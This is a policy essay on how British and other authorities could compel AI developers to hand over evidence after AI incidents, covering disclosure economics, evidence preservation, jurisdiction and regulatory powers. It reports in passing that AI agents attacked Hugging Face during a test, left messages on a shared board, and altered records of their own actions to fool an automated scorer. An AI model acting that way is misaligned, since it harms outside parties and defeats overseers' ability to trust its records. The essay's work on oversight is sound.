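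The argument also applies to an AI incident. Suppose each company's handling of an incident deserves a score from 0 to 100, every score is equally likely, and each company holds a record proving its own score.

1. If every company stayed silent, outsiders would assume the average, 50.
2. Companies scoring above 50 would then do better to release their records.
3. Outsiders would realise that the silent companies all scored below 50, and would assume 25.
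4. Companies scoring above 25 would now release their records too, and so on down the scale.

Eventually every company discloses its score, except perhaps one that scored zero and has nothing to gain by disclosing it. No legal power is needed, because staying silent amounts to admitting a low score. If this always worked, a non-statutory reviewer could ask for everything and assume the worst about anything withheld.

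The result depends on four conditions:

- The company has the record, and outsiders know that it does.
- Releasing the record costs nothing.
- The company can withhold the record but cannot forge it.
- Outsiders treat silence with suspicion, and the company cares what they think.

AI companies often fail the second condition, because evidence can expose trade secrets or help someone sue them. On 27 November the Commons business committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give MPs the unredacted report or the missing information, because the material was commercially sensitive. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

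Anthropic might have written the same letter whether the redacted evidence was reassuring or alarming. Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that companies may withhold even moderately good news when releasing it is costly, which makes it harder to tell them from companies withholding bad news. A reviewer can sometimes reduce that cost by reading the evidence in private, as METR did, but then everyone else has to trust the reviewer.

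### When nobody knows that a record exists

The economist Ronald Dye relaxed the first condition in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). In his model, outsiders cannot tell whether a silent company is hiding something or has nothing to release, and a company that has nothing cannot prove it. The chain of reasoning then stops partway down the scale.

Suppose that only half of the companies in the example have a record. Those without one have an average score of 50 and have to stay silent. A company with a low score can also stay silent and be mistaken for one of them. At a cut-off score of about 41, a company does equally well by releasing its record or withholding it. The silent group then includes companies with no record, which average 50, and companies withholding scores that average about 21. Together they average about 41, so no company below the cut-off gains by releasing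 its record.

If 90% of companies have a record, the cut-off falls to 24, and at 99% it falls to 9. As outsiders become more certain that a record exists, fewer companies gain by hiding it. An investigator can use this even without legal powers. Before any incident, a company could publish a list of the kinds of record it keeps, such as alerts, incident tickets and shutdown decisions. It could not then imply afterwards that it had nothing to hand over.

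Dye's argument also explains why some refusals reveal more than others. If a company refused to release transcripts of a test that it admits running, outsiders would have some reason to think badly of it. But they learn almost nothing if it is silent about an engineer's warning, because most companies would have no such warning to disclose. The Hugging Face message board was once a secret of this kind. The public had no reason to ask for a copy until OpenAI disclosed that it existed, which it first did on 5 August in a talk at a security conference, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

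### What a clean result proves

The following example uses invented numbers to show how much compulsion matters. Before an investigation, there is a 30% chance that the company was seriously at fault. If it was, there is an 80% chance that a damning record exists, such as a message in which a manager dismisses a warning. If it was not, no such record exists. If there is a record, a company cooperating voluntarily has a 25% chance of handing it over, and compulsion would raise this to 90%.

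Here is what would happen over 1,000 such incidents:

| | Voluntary cooperation | Compulsion |
|---|---|---|
| Serious fault, and the investigator gets the record | 60 | 216 |
| Serious fault, but the investigator finds nothing | 240 | 84 |
| No serious fault, so there is nothing to find | 700 | 700 |
| Chance of serious fault when the investigator finds nothing | 240 out of 940, about 26% | 84 out of 784, about 11% |

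If *h* is the chance that the company hands over an existing record, the general formula is:

chance of fault after finding nothing = 0.3 × (1 − 0.8*h*) ÷ (1 − 0.24*h*)

A damning record proves the same thing whether the investigator compelled its disclosure or received it voluntarily. A voluntary investigation is weaker when it finds nothing, because that lowers the chance of fault only from 30% to about 26%. A minister could truthfully announce that an independent review had found no evidence of serious fault, but the public would learn very little from it.

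This also hurts the company in the 700 of 1,000 cases where it did nothing seriously wrong, because a voluntary review can barely improve its reputation. A company confident in its conduct might therefore benefit from accepting a formal demand or letting the investigator search its messages directly.

Even if compulsion made companies hand over every damning record, the chance of fault after a clean result would still be about 8%, because some faults leave no record. Compulsion might also make staff more careful about what they write. If that meant damning records existed in only 60% of cases of serious fault, the chance of fault after a clean result under compulsion would be about 16%, which is higher than 11% but still well below 26%.

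The 25% figure matters most, and nobody knows its true value. If a company's lawyers collected everything relevant and released it in good faith, 70% could be more realistic, and a clean result would lower the chance of fault to about 16%. But outsiders can't easily tell such a company from one that searched selectively, so they have little reason to assume the higher figure.

### Whether outside checks are enough

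Even without compulsion, investigators can check a company's evidence against other sources. The METR team did this at OpenAI by tracing messages back to transcripts, which exposed gaps in the early set of transcripts and showed that the final set was nearly complete. Victims can compare the company's account with their own logs, and AISI already holds transcripts of its own tests. These checks are often enough to establish what the agents did, especially when they attacked someone outside the company.

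These checks work because a second record exists. The agents' messages left copies on the message board, and the intrusions left traces at Hugging Face. But an engineer's warning to a manager may leave no copy outside the company's own chat system. If that warning were the damning record in the illustration, even a perfect check on the transcripts would not change the 25%.

Investigators can look for weaker substitutes inside the company. Monitoring systems usually record when they raised an alert and who acknowledged it. If incident tickets are numbered consecutively, a gap suggests a missing ticket. An investigator could also interview the people on call separately and ask each whom they contacted. If such checks raised the chance of getting the record from 25% to 50%, finding nothing would lower the chance of fault to about 20%. This is a worthwhile improvement but still well short of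 the result with compulsion.

Most of these checks also depend on the company's consent. OpenAI had to supply the message board before METR could compare it with the transcripts, and a company worried about its staff's messages could refuse to release the alert log. A reviewer should therefore publish a list of what the company declined to provide, so that readers can judge how thorough the search was.

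### Keeping the evidence

Investigators cannot obtain evidence that no longer exists, with or without compulsion. The first request after an incident should be for the company to preserve:

- an encrypted copy of the exact model, with its settings and instructions, so that someone can replay the incident;
- the test environment and tools, or enough detail to simulate them;
- the full transcripts, including runs that seemed to go well;
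- any shared system in which agents could have left messages, copied before staff clean or replace it;
- monitoring alerts, and the staff messages about them.

Security teams understandably want to remove whatever the attackers used. OpenAI had good reason to replace its compromised system on 6 July, and AISI and GitHub had good reason to remove the files an agent had left in public. Ordinary computer forensics preserves the evidence by copying a system before repairing it. Copying takes time, which may be hard to justify during an attack, but an hour's delay is often acceptable once the system is offline.

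If a developer keeps a dangerous model, someone might steal or misuse it. Encryption and restricted access reduce that risk without destroying the evidence. The investigators could work at the company, on machines with no internet connection and with simulated tools, much as AISI did. Storing one model would cost a developer very little compared with training it.

On the day an incident becomes public, a minister could ask the company to keep the model and the transcripts, before choosing a reviewer or writing the terms of reference. The company could ignore the request without penalty. But a refusal would be unusually revealing, because everyone knows these records exist and keeping them, unlike publishing them, would not expose trade secrets.

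No one can make such a request before an incident is known, so developers also need to keep records routinely. A company that deleted its logs after 60 days could have lost the evidence of the Medicare breach before the Australian government heard about it. One that deleted them after six months could have lost the January transcripts that led Anthropic to identify its fourth incident.

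## Legal powers over AI developers: how far they reach and what they cost

A statutory inquiry can compel evidence only from people and companies that a British court can reach. For an inquiry into an NHS trust, that usually includes almost everyone with relevant evidence. For a frontier AI developer, it may include only a sales and policy office in London, while the engineers, managers and servers are in California.

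### Grenfell and the witnesses in France

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry met this limit despite having full statutory powers. The tower's cladding panels, which the inquiry found were the main reason the fire spread so fast, came from Arconic Architectural Products, a French company with an American parent. The inquiry wanted to ask Arconic's staff what they had known about the danger. But several current and former employees living outside Britain refused to give evidence, including Claude Wehrle, a technical manager who had dealt with the panels' fire performance.

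The witnesses relied on a French law of 1968, usually called the blocking statute. The law makes it a crime to hand over commercial or technical information for use in foreign legal proceedings, except through official channels such as treaties. The maximum penalty for an individual is six months in prison and a fine of €18,000. Lawyers for the bereaved disputed that the law applied, and French prosecutors have hardly ever used it. But the inquiry's chair, Sir Martin Moore-Bick, could not make the witnesses attend.

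Arconic's president, Claude Schmidt, did give evidence in February 2021, and the company disclosed internal documents. In a 2015 email, Wehrle had warned that the panels were dangerous on façades. The inquiry concluded in its final report, published in September 2024, that Arconic had deliberately concealed the true extent of the danger from the market.

The inquiry still made a damning finding against the company without the absent witnesses, because the documents were sufficient evidence. But it could not ask Wehrle who had read the warning and how they had replied. An inquiry would be in a much worse position if an AI developer kept both its engineers and its internal messages in California.

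### A developer in California and one in London

The Supreme Court considered a similar problem in 2021. The Serious Fraud Office, which can demand documents when it investigates fraud, had handed a notice to an executive of the engineering group KBR who was in London for a meeting. The court ruled that the notice could not make the group's American parent company, which had no place of business in Britain, produce documents it held abroad. Courts presume that Parliament does not legislate for foreigners' conduct overseas unless an Act indicates otherwise. A court would probably apply the same presumption to a notice under the Inquiries Act, although the KBR case was not about inquiries.

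For a Californian developer with a London office, the likely position is:

- *Staff who live in Britain* would have to attend and answer questions, even about events in California.
- *The British subsidiary* would have to produce records in its custody or control. These might include files that London staff open in their ordinary work, although the company could argue that only its parent controls them.
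- *The American parent*, which holds the transcripts, the model and most of the managers' messages, would probably be out of reach.
- *Engineers in San Francisco* could ignore a notice unless they came to Britain.

An inquiry could ask American courts for help, but they might refuse. A federal law, section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code, lets American judges order people to give evidence for use in a foreign "tribunal". In 2022 the US Supreme Court ruled that this term covers only governmental or intergovernmental bodies that adjudicate disputes. A British inquiry cannot rule on anyone's liability, so a developer could argue strongly that it does not qualify. Treaties on legal assistance offer another route, but only for criminal investigations.

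A developer based in London is much more exposed to British legal powers. Google DeepMind could not avoid a notice by moving its records to an American server if the British company could still retrieve them, although its researchers in California could ignore one. British powers are therefore strongest against the developer that ministers could most easily summon without using them.

### The main forms of compulsion

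Several other powers exist or are close to becoming law in Britain and elsewhere, though legislatures designed most of them for other purposes.

| Power | Who starts it | Whom it reaches | Main gap | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review with an agreed trigger for conversion | A minister | People and companies in Britain | Parent companies abroad | Available now |
| Expert report under financial services law | A financial regulator | Financial firms | Most AI developers | In force |
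| Notices and expert reports under the Online Safety Act | Ofcom, the communications regulator | Online services with British users | Incidents in a developer's own tests | In force |
| Duty of candour | An inquiry or investigation | Public bodies and officials | Most private companies | Bill sent to the Lords in July 2026 |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU | Models used only for research | Enforceable since August 2026 |
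| US state reporting laws | The developer, by reporting | Frontier AI developers | Most incidents without deaths or injuries | California's in force; New York's due in January 2027 |
| US state subpoenas and lawsuits | A state attorney general | Companies that American courts can reach | Matters outside the legal claim | California's case against OpenAI began in November 2026 |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Ministers and regulators | Essential services and their suppliers | Details left to later regulations | Still before Parliament at the end of November 2026 |

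### Agreeing in advance when to convert

Converting a review into a statutory inquiry is the only one of these powers that a minister could use against an AI company now. It would be more effective if the minister stated in the terms of reference exactly what would trigger conversion. For example, if the company had not supplied a requested record within 28 days, the chair would notify the minister, who would convert the review within another 14 days or explain to Parliament why not.

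A published trigger would deal with a weakness in the Essex inquiry, where staff could reasonably wait to see whether ministers would act. The company would know the date when its position would change.

The promise would not legally bind the minister. A company could also avoid the trigger by sending an inadequate reply on day 27, so the chair should decide whether a reply is good enough. The larger problem is that the trigger would be a serious threat to Google DeepMind but only a mild one to OpenAI.

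### Regulators that can order a report

Financial regulators have a power that would suit AI incidents rather well. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, they can order an investigation by an outside expert, whom the Act calls a skilled person:

1. The regulator decides what it wants to know and sets the scope.
2. It appoints an expert itself, or tells the firm to nominate one for approval.
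3. The firm pays.
4. The firm's contractors, as well as the firm, must help the expert.
5. The expert reports to the regulator.

When a regulator orders an expert report, the firm pays for it but cannot exclude awkward questions. OpenAI's agreement with METR, by contrast, excluded the question of whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. A regulator can also order a report without setting up a public inquiry. However, the expert is often a consultancy that hopes to work for similar firms in future, so some conflicts of interest remain.

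The public may also learn very little, because these reports are normally confidential. In 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority commissioned one on how Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses. It received the report in 2016 but published only a summary. The House of Commons Treasury Committee published the full version in February 2018, against the regulator's wishes. A similar power over AI developers should require the expert to write a public version as well.

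The Online Safety Act 2023 gives Ofcom the same kind of power over online services. Ofcom can demand information, interview staff and require a company to demonstrate how its systems work, including by running a test. A company that fails to comply faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in some cases managers can be prosecuted. These penalties are far more serious than the £1,000 fine in the Inquiries Act.

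Ofcom can use these powers only for its online safety work, which mainly concerns illegal content and the protection of children. Some AI chatbots come under the Act, but Ofcom would struggle to justify a notice about an agent that escapes from a developer's private test and attacks another company.

Foreign companies may refuse to obey a British law even when it applies to them. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information, with a further £100 for each day of delay. 4chan's lawyers said it would not pay, and it had already sued Ofcom in an American court. A large AI developer would find it harder to refuse, because it has British staff, customers and contracts to protect.

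### The duty of candour

The Public Office (Accountability) Bill is of limited use here because it is aimed at public authorities and officials. As introduced, it could also cover some private bodies with public responsibilities, such as contractors. A company running an AI service for a government department might therefore have to be candid about a failure of that service, but it would not have to volunteer anything about an experiment in its own laboratory. The bill would cover AISI, which is a public body, and this could have mattered in July if AISI had been less open about its own incident.

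Parliament could extend the duty to frontier AI developers. This would address the hardest problem in a voluntary investigation, which is that nobody outside the company knows which messages to ask for. But the duty would be hard to enforce for the same reason, since officials would usually discover a breach only if a former employee, a leak or a lawsuit later revealed the message.

### What the European Commission can demand

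The European Union has the most direct powers over AI developers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can require documents and information from a provider (Article 91), and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so (Article 92). The evaluation can include access to the source code. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model (Article 93), and fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

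These powers apply to any company that supplies a model in the EU, including American companies headquartered elsewhere. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. This solves the territorial problem better than anything in the Inquiries Act, although the Commission has the advantage of a market of around 450 million people.

Providers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The Act's definition requires actual harm, such as a death or serious damage to property. A voluntary code of practice also covers serious cybersecurity breaches and asks for a first report on them within five days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta has not.

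The July incident exposes a gap in these rules. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and OpenAI says the main model in the Hugging Face attack was such a prototype. The Commission could ask about OpenAI's released models and might argue that the prototype bears on their risks, but OpenAI would have a reasonable case for refusing to answer questions about the prototype.

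Britain might benefit from the information the Commission collects. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that Article 78(5) lets the Commission share confidential information with countries that have signed suitable agreements. But that provision refers to regulatory authorities in those countries, and AISI is not a regulator. The government might have to name a regulator before it could receive any of this information.

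### American laws on reporting incidents

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring frontier AI developers to report "critical safety incidents", which all three define the same way. In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, concluded that OpenAI arguably did not have to report the Hugging Face attack.

Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, at least a bodily injury. Nobody was hurt, so only the fourth could apply. It has three parts:

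1. The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring.
2. This must have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.
3. It must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena thought the first two were arguable and the third was the hardest to meet. The evidence on the first has become stronger since. METR found in August that agents had altered records of their own actions, apparently to fool an automated scorer. But the developer would have needed to do much of that investigation before knowing whether it had to report. Arnold and Llerena argue that it makes little sense to require such information before a report, because the report is supposed to produce it.

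Officials would learn very little even from a reportable incident, because the laws require little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena would lower the threshold for a basic report, include models that companies use only internally, and give officials the power to investigate further. They would also let developers send the full account after dealing with the immediate danger. This order seems right, because a short notice takes almost no effort, and officials who have received one can at least ask the company to keep its logs.

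Reporting laws also depend on the developer noticing the incident. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes a director at Palo Alto Networks who argued that mandatory reporting would achieve little without proper monitoring of what agents are doing, and who cited the Medicare breach in Australia. Her company sells security products, but the Medicare case supports her argument.

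### Subpoenas and lawsuits

American states can obtain a company's records without a special AI law. A state attorney general who suspects a breach of consumer protection law can usually issue a subpoena before deciding whether to sue. Alabama and California have used their legal powers against OpenAI. California sued on 16 November 2026, and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reported the state's claim that inadequate safeguards had made the Hugging Face attack foreseeable.

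If the case proceeds, California's lawyers can demand internal messages and question OpenAI's staff under oath. To prove that the attack was foreseeable, they would want to know who had seen the early warnings and why the test continued. The METR team's terms did not cover either question, and no British minister can compel a manager in San Francisco to answer.

A lawsuit is nevertheless a poor replacement for an investigation. The lawyers look for evidence that helps them win, not every cause of the incident. The parties may agree to keep documents secret, and OpenAI could settle before any of them became public. The case will probably also make OpenAI more careful about what it tells anyone else. A British reviewer might get some excellent evidence in a few years, or none.

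### A federal investigator for AI

The Institute for Law and AI has proposed a federal investigator for AI incidents, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes and other serious transport accidents. The NTSB is independent of the regulators, has about 400 staff, and can issue subpoenas. It identifies the causes of accidents and makes recommendations but cannot punish anyone or order changes. American law also bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to fear its conclusions.

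Airlines and manufacturers take part in the NTSB's investigations by supplying engineers who understand the aircraft, but they may not send lawyers or insurers. An AI investigator would need the same kind of help, since few outsiders understand a developer's test systems. Relying on a company that may be at fault is risky, and the research organisation RAND warned in *Safety in the Skies* (1999) that such conflicts of interest could compromise the NTSB's work. The NTSB can exclude a company that misbehaves and continue without it, which METR could not have done at OpenAI.

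Subpoenas also cannot recover records that were never made or no longer exist. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight. Two months later the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that Boeing had still not supplied the names of the 25 people on its door team. Boeing provided them soon afterwards, but it could not produce records of who had removed the panel at the factory and failed to bolt it back, apparently because nobody had made any. The factory's security cameras had also recorded over the relevant footage.

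A US federal investigator would solve the territorial problem, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all American companies and an American subpoena would cover their parent companies, engineers and servers. Britain would then need a way to take part. In aviation, an international agreement lets countries with a close connection to a crash, such as the one where the aircraft was designed, send a representative to the investigation. No such agreement covers AI, so if an American company's AI agent damaged a British hospital, the British government would have to negotiate access while the investigation was under way.

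The proposal would need an Act of Congress, and it would not help a British minister until one passed. It is still the better design for incidents at American companies, because Britain could not create an equivalent power over them by itself.

### What the Commons committee wants

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took a broader approach in its report of 18 November 2026. It identified ten gaps in Britain's rules for AI safety and made recommendations on each. Several bear directly on investigations:

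- *Model access.* The government has no statutory power to obtain a model for testing, so AISI depends on the developer's agreement.
- *Incident reporting.* Developers have no general duty to tell the government when something goes wrong.
- *Verification.* Nobody has to check a company's safety claims independently.
- *Internal use.* Controls on training, containment and the use of models inside the company are too weak.
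- *Power to stop.* Officials cannot restrict or halt a model's deployment.
- *Whistleblowers.* Staff who raise concerns have too little protection.

The committee also suggested a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. It emphasised that AISI is not a regulator, and that a government accountable to Parliament should decide what risk is acceptable. Powers to demand models and halt deployments would need an official body to exercise them. AISI would be a convenient choice because it has more than 100 technical specialists, but developers' staff may speak less freely to researchers who can also penalise their employer.

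The committee's attention to internal use is especially valuable because all the incidents of summer 2026 happened in testing or development. A power to inspect models only at release would not have covered any of them. But none of the ten gaps is specifically the lack of a body to investigate reported incidents. With mandatory reporting, ministers would learn that they needed an investigation, but they would still face the same choice between a voluntary review and a statutory inquiry.

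The report also acknowledges that most leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction. In response, the committee proposes international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety, and has asked for evidence on how Britain could pursue one during its 2027 G20 presidency. An agreement between countries to help with each other's investigations would be a modest but useful part of such a convention.

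### The government's plans

Ministers have moved some way towards compulsion since September. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) accepted that the government could not rely solely on the companies to assess their own risks. He announced work on how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm, and said it was considering changing the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that organisations report near misses and others can learn from AI incidents. Muncaster reported that, in a speech the same day, Narayan included "ensuring serious AI incidents can be properly reviewed" among the aims.

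The government tabled an AI amendment to the bill on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents occur and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Parliament is therefore being asked to approve an outline, and ministers will settle most of the practical rules later.

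Smith (2026), a critic of the amendment, gave a more dramatic account in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writing that the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and impose sanctions on those that refused. A developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model.

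If Smith is right, this would be by far the strongest British power over foreign developers and the closest to what an investigator needs. It might even cover a test like OpenAI's if the regulations applied to a supplier's whole business, not just the product the energy company had bought. Ministers should settle this in the regulations, because the most dangerous models may have no outside customers. The clause would not guarantee that a foreign company complied, as Ofcom's experience with 4chan suggests, but a developer that supplies British power stations and hospitals would have a large business to lose.

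Smith's complaint about scrutiny also has some merit, since the government introduced the clause late in the Lords. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November. The bill had not become law by 30 November, when the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) said that the government would pass it. The bill would also require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A water company attacked by an AI agent would therefore have a clear reporting deadline, even if the later regulations set none for the agent's developer.

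Burnham's immediate request was for the companies to be transparent and work with AISI. The government has not yet replied to the committee's ten points.

Legislation of this kind is slow. According to *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026), the cyber bill has been in development for more than five years, and a Lords committee still thought it fell short. Passing a law is also not enough without the means to enforce it. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the minister recalled that early laws protecting child factory workers had achieved little until Parliament created inspectors in 1833. Similarly, an official with the power to demand 481 million AI transcripts could not make use of them without a way to search them.

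### Cost and delay

The most familiar objection to compulsion is that statutory inquiries are slow and expensive. The Grenfell inquiry took seven years and cost more than £170 million. If an inquiry into an AI incident took as long, most of the engineers would probably have moved to other jobs before it reported.

But the power to compel evidence is only a small part of that cost. The Grenfell inquiry covered 72 deaths, dozens of organisations and decades of building regulation. The Leveson inquiry into the press, which had the same powers, reported in 16 months and cost about £5.4 million, though it completed only the first part of its planned work. An inquiry into one company and a few weeks of agent activity could be shorter still.

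A statutory inquiry would stay short only if the minister kept it narrow. Victims would want it to cover the regulator's failures, rival companies would want to be left out, and MPs would want a verdict on AI in general. Ministers could resist these pressures with tight terms of reference and a deadline for an interim report. A regulator-ordered report would be cheaper, because it needs no public hearings and the company pays for it. Length and cost are therefore good reasons not to hold a Grenfell-style inquiry into every AI incident, but much weaker reasons not to give somebody the power to demand a developer's logs.

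### Lawyers and informal access

A company that receives a formal demand will pass it to its lawyers. They may answer only the questions in it, claim privilege over the rest, and prepare each witness so thoroughly that the answers become useless. The Post Office inquiry's experience shows that a formal demand does not by itself make a company open.

But companies are also cautious in voluntary investigations, as OpenAI's terms for METR showed. They become defensive mainly because they expect to be sued, and that risk exists with or without a subpoena. The best remedy is to limit how others can use the investigator's findings, as American law does for the NTSB. Most organisations have answered the Essex inquiry's ordinary requests, even though it has the power to issue notices.

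Losing early access would be a more serious drawback. METR and Redwood arrived at OpenAI nine days after the company had connected its agents to the attack, when a statutory inquiry would probably still have been setting up. If the prospect of compulsion led companies to refuse such visits, the public could lose the quickest and most technically expert account of an incident and get a better one only years later.

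Accident investigators avoid this choice because they have legal powers from the first day and rarely need to use them. Their engineers can begin informally within hours. There is also some evidence that AI companies keep inviting outsiders in after governments acquire powers over them. Anthropic gave METR staff almost employee-level access in October 2026, after California's reporting law and the EU's enforcement powers had come into effect. Those laws had barely been used by then, so this does not show whether tougher enforcement would discourage such access.

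The power can be designed to encourage companies to cooperate. An investigator could credit a company in the report for what it volunteered, and use formal notices only for records it withheld. Officials should not be able to treat early cooperation as a reason to fine a company.

### Trade secrets and stolen models

Companies have strong reasons to be careful with their secrets. A frontier model may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and anyone who copied it could misuse it without safeguards. Training methods are also valuable to competitors.

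Letting officials read evidence in private guards against deliberate disclosure but not theft. The government's security record supports the companies' concern about theft. Narayan told Parliament in October that two pilot programmes had found 1,352 vulnerabilities in code from 18 participating departments. Attackers hit the Department for Work and Pensions the following month. A developer would be right to object if an official asked it to send a dangerous model to Whitehall.

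An investigator rarely needs to take the model away. The Commission can evaluate models remotely under the AI Act, and METR worked on OpenAI's premises. British legislation could require the company to provide a secure room, a replay of the incident and any records the investigator chooses, and forbid officials from removing the model. That would protect the company's most valuable secret while letting the investigator test its explanation. Less sensitive material, such as a record of a manager's decision to ignore an alert, could be embarrassing without being a trade secret.

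### Leaving Britain

The last objection is that developers might move work abroad or keep their best models from British customers. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain, and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain relies on foreign models for cyber defence as well as for business, so delays could harm both.

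These figures do not show that investigation powers cause delays. Britain had the 7% without a frontier AI statute, so something else must explain most of it, perhaps data protection law or commercial priorities. The EU's figure is higher, but its AI Act contains far more than a power to investigate. Companies are much more likely to avoid a country because of rules that apply to every release than because of a power that officials would use only after a rare and serious incident.

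California is a better test of whether developers will leave. It has had a frontier AI law since January 2026 and is now suing OpenAI, but OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters there. They depend on local engineers and investors whom they could not easily replace elsewhere. Britain has less of this leverage, except over Google DeepMind. DeepMind would probably not leave London over an inspection power, but it could run its riskiest tests in California without anyone outside the company noticing. A law that covered developers supplying British customers, wherever they ran their tests, would remove most of the advantage of moving tests abroad.

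The American government may be a greater obstacle than the companies. Muncaster reported that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining the latest frontier models, and that AISI resumed its work only in October, after talks with the developers and Washington. American officials could stop that access again if they thought Britain was using a new law to extract secrets from American companies. The government should try to secure Washington's agreement before a minister sends a compulsory demand to a developer's headquarters in California. If Washington refuses, the government should expect AISI to lose some of its access.
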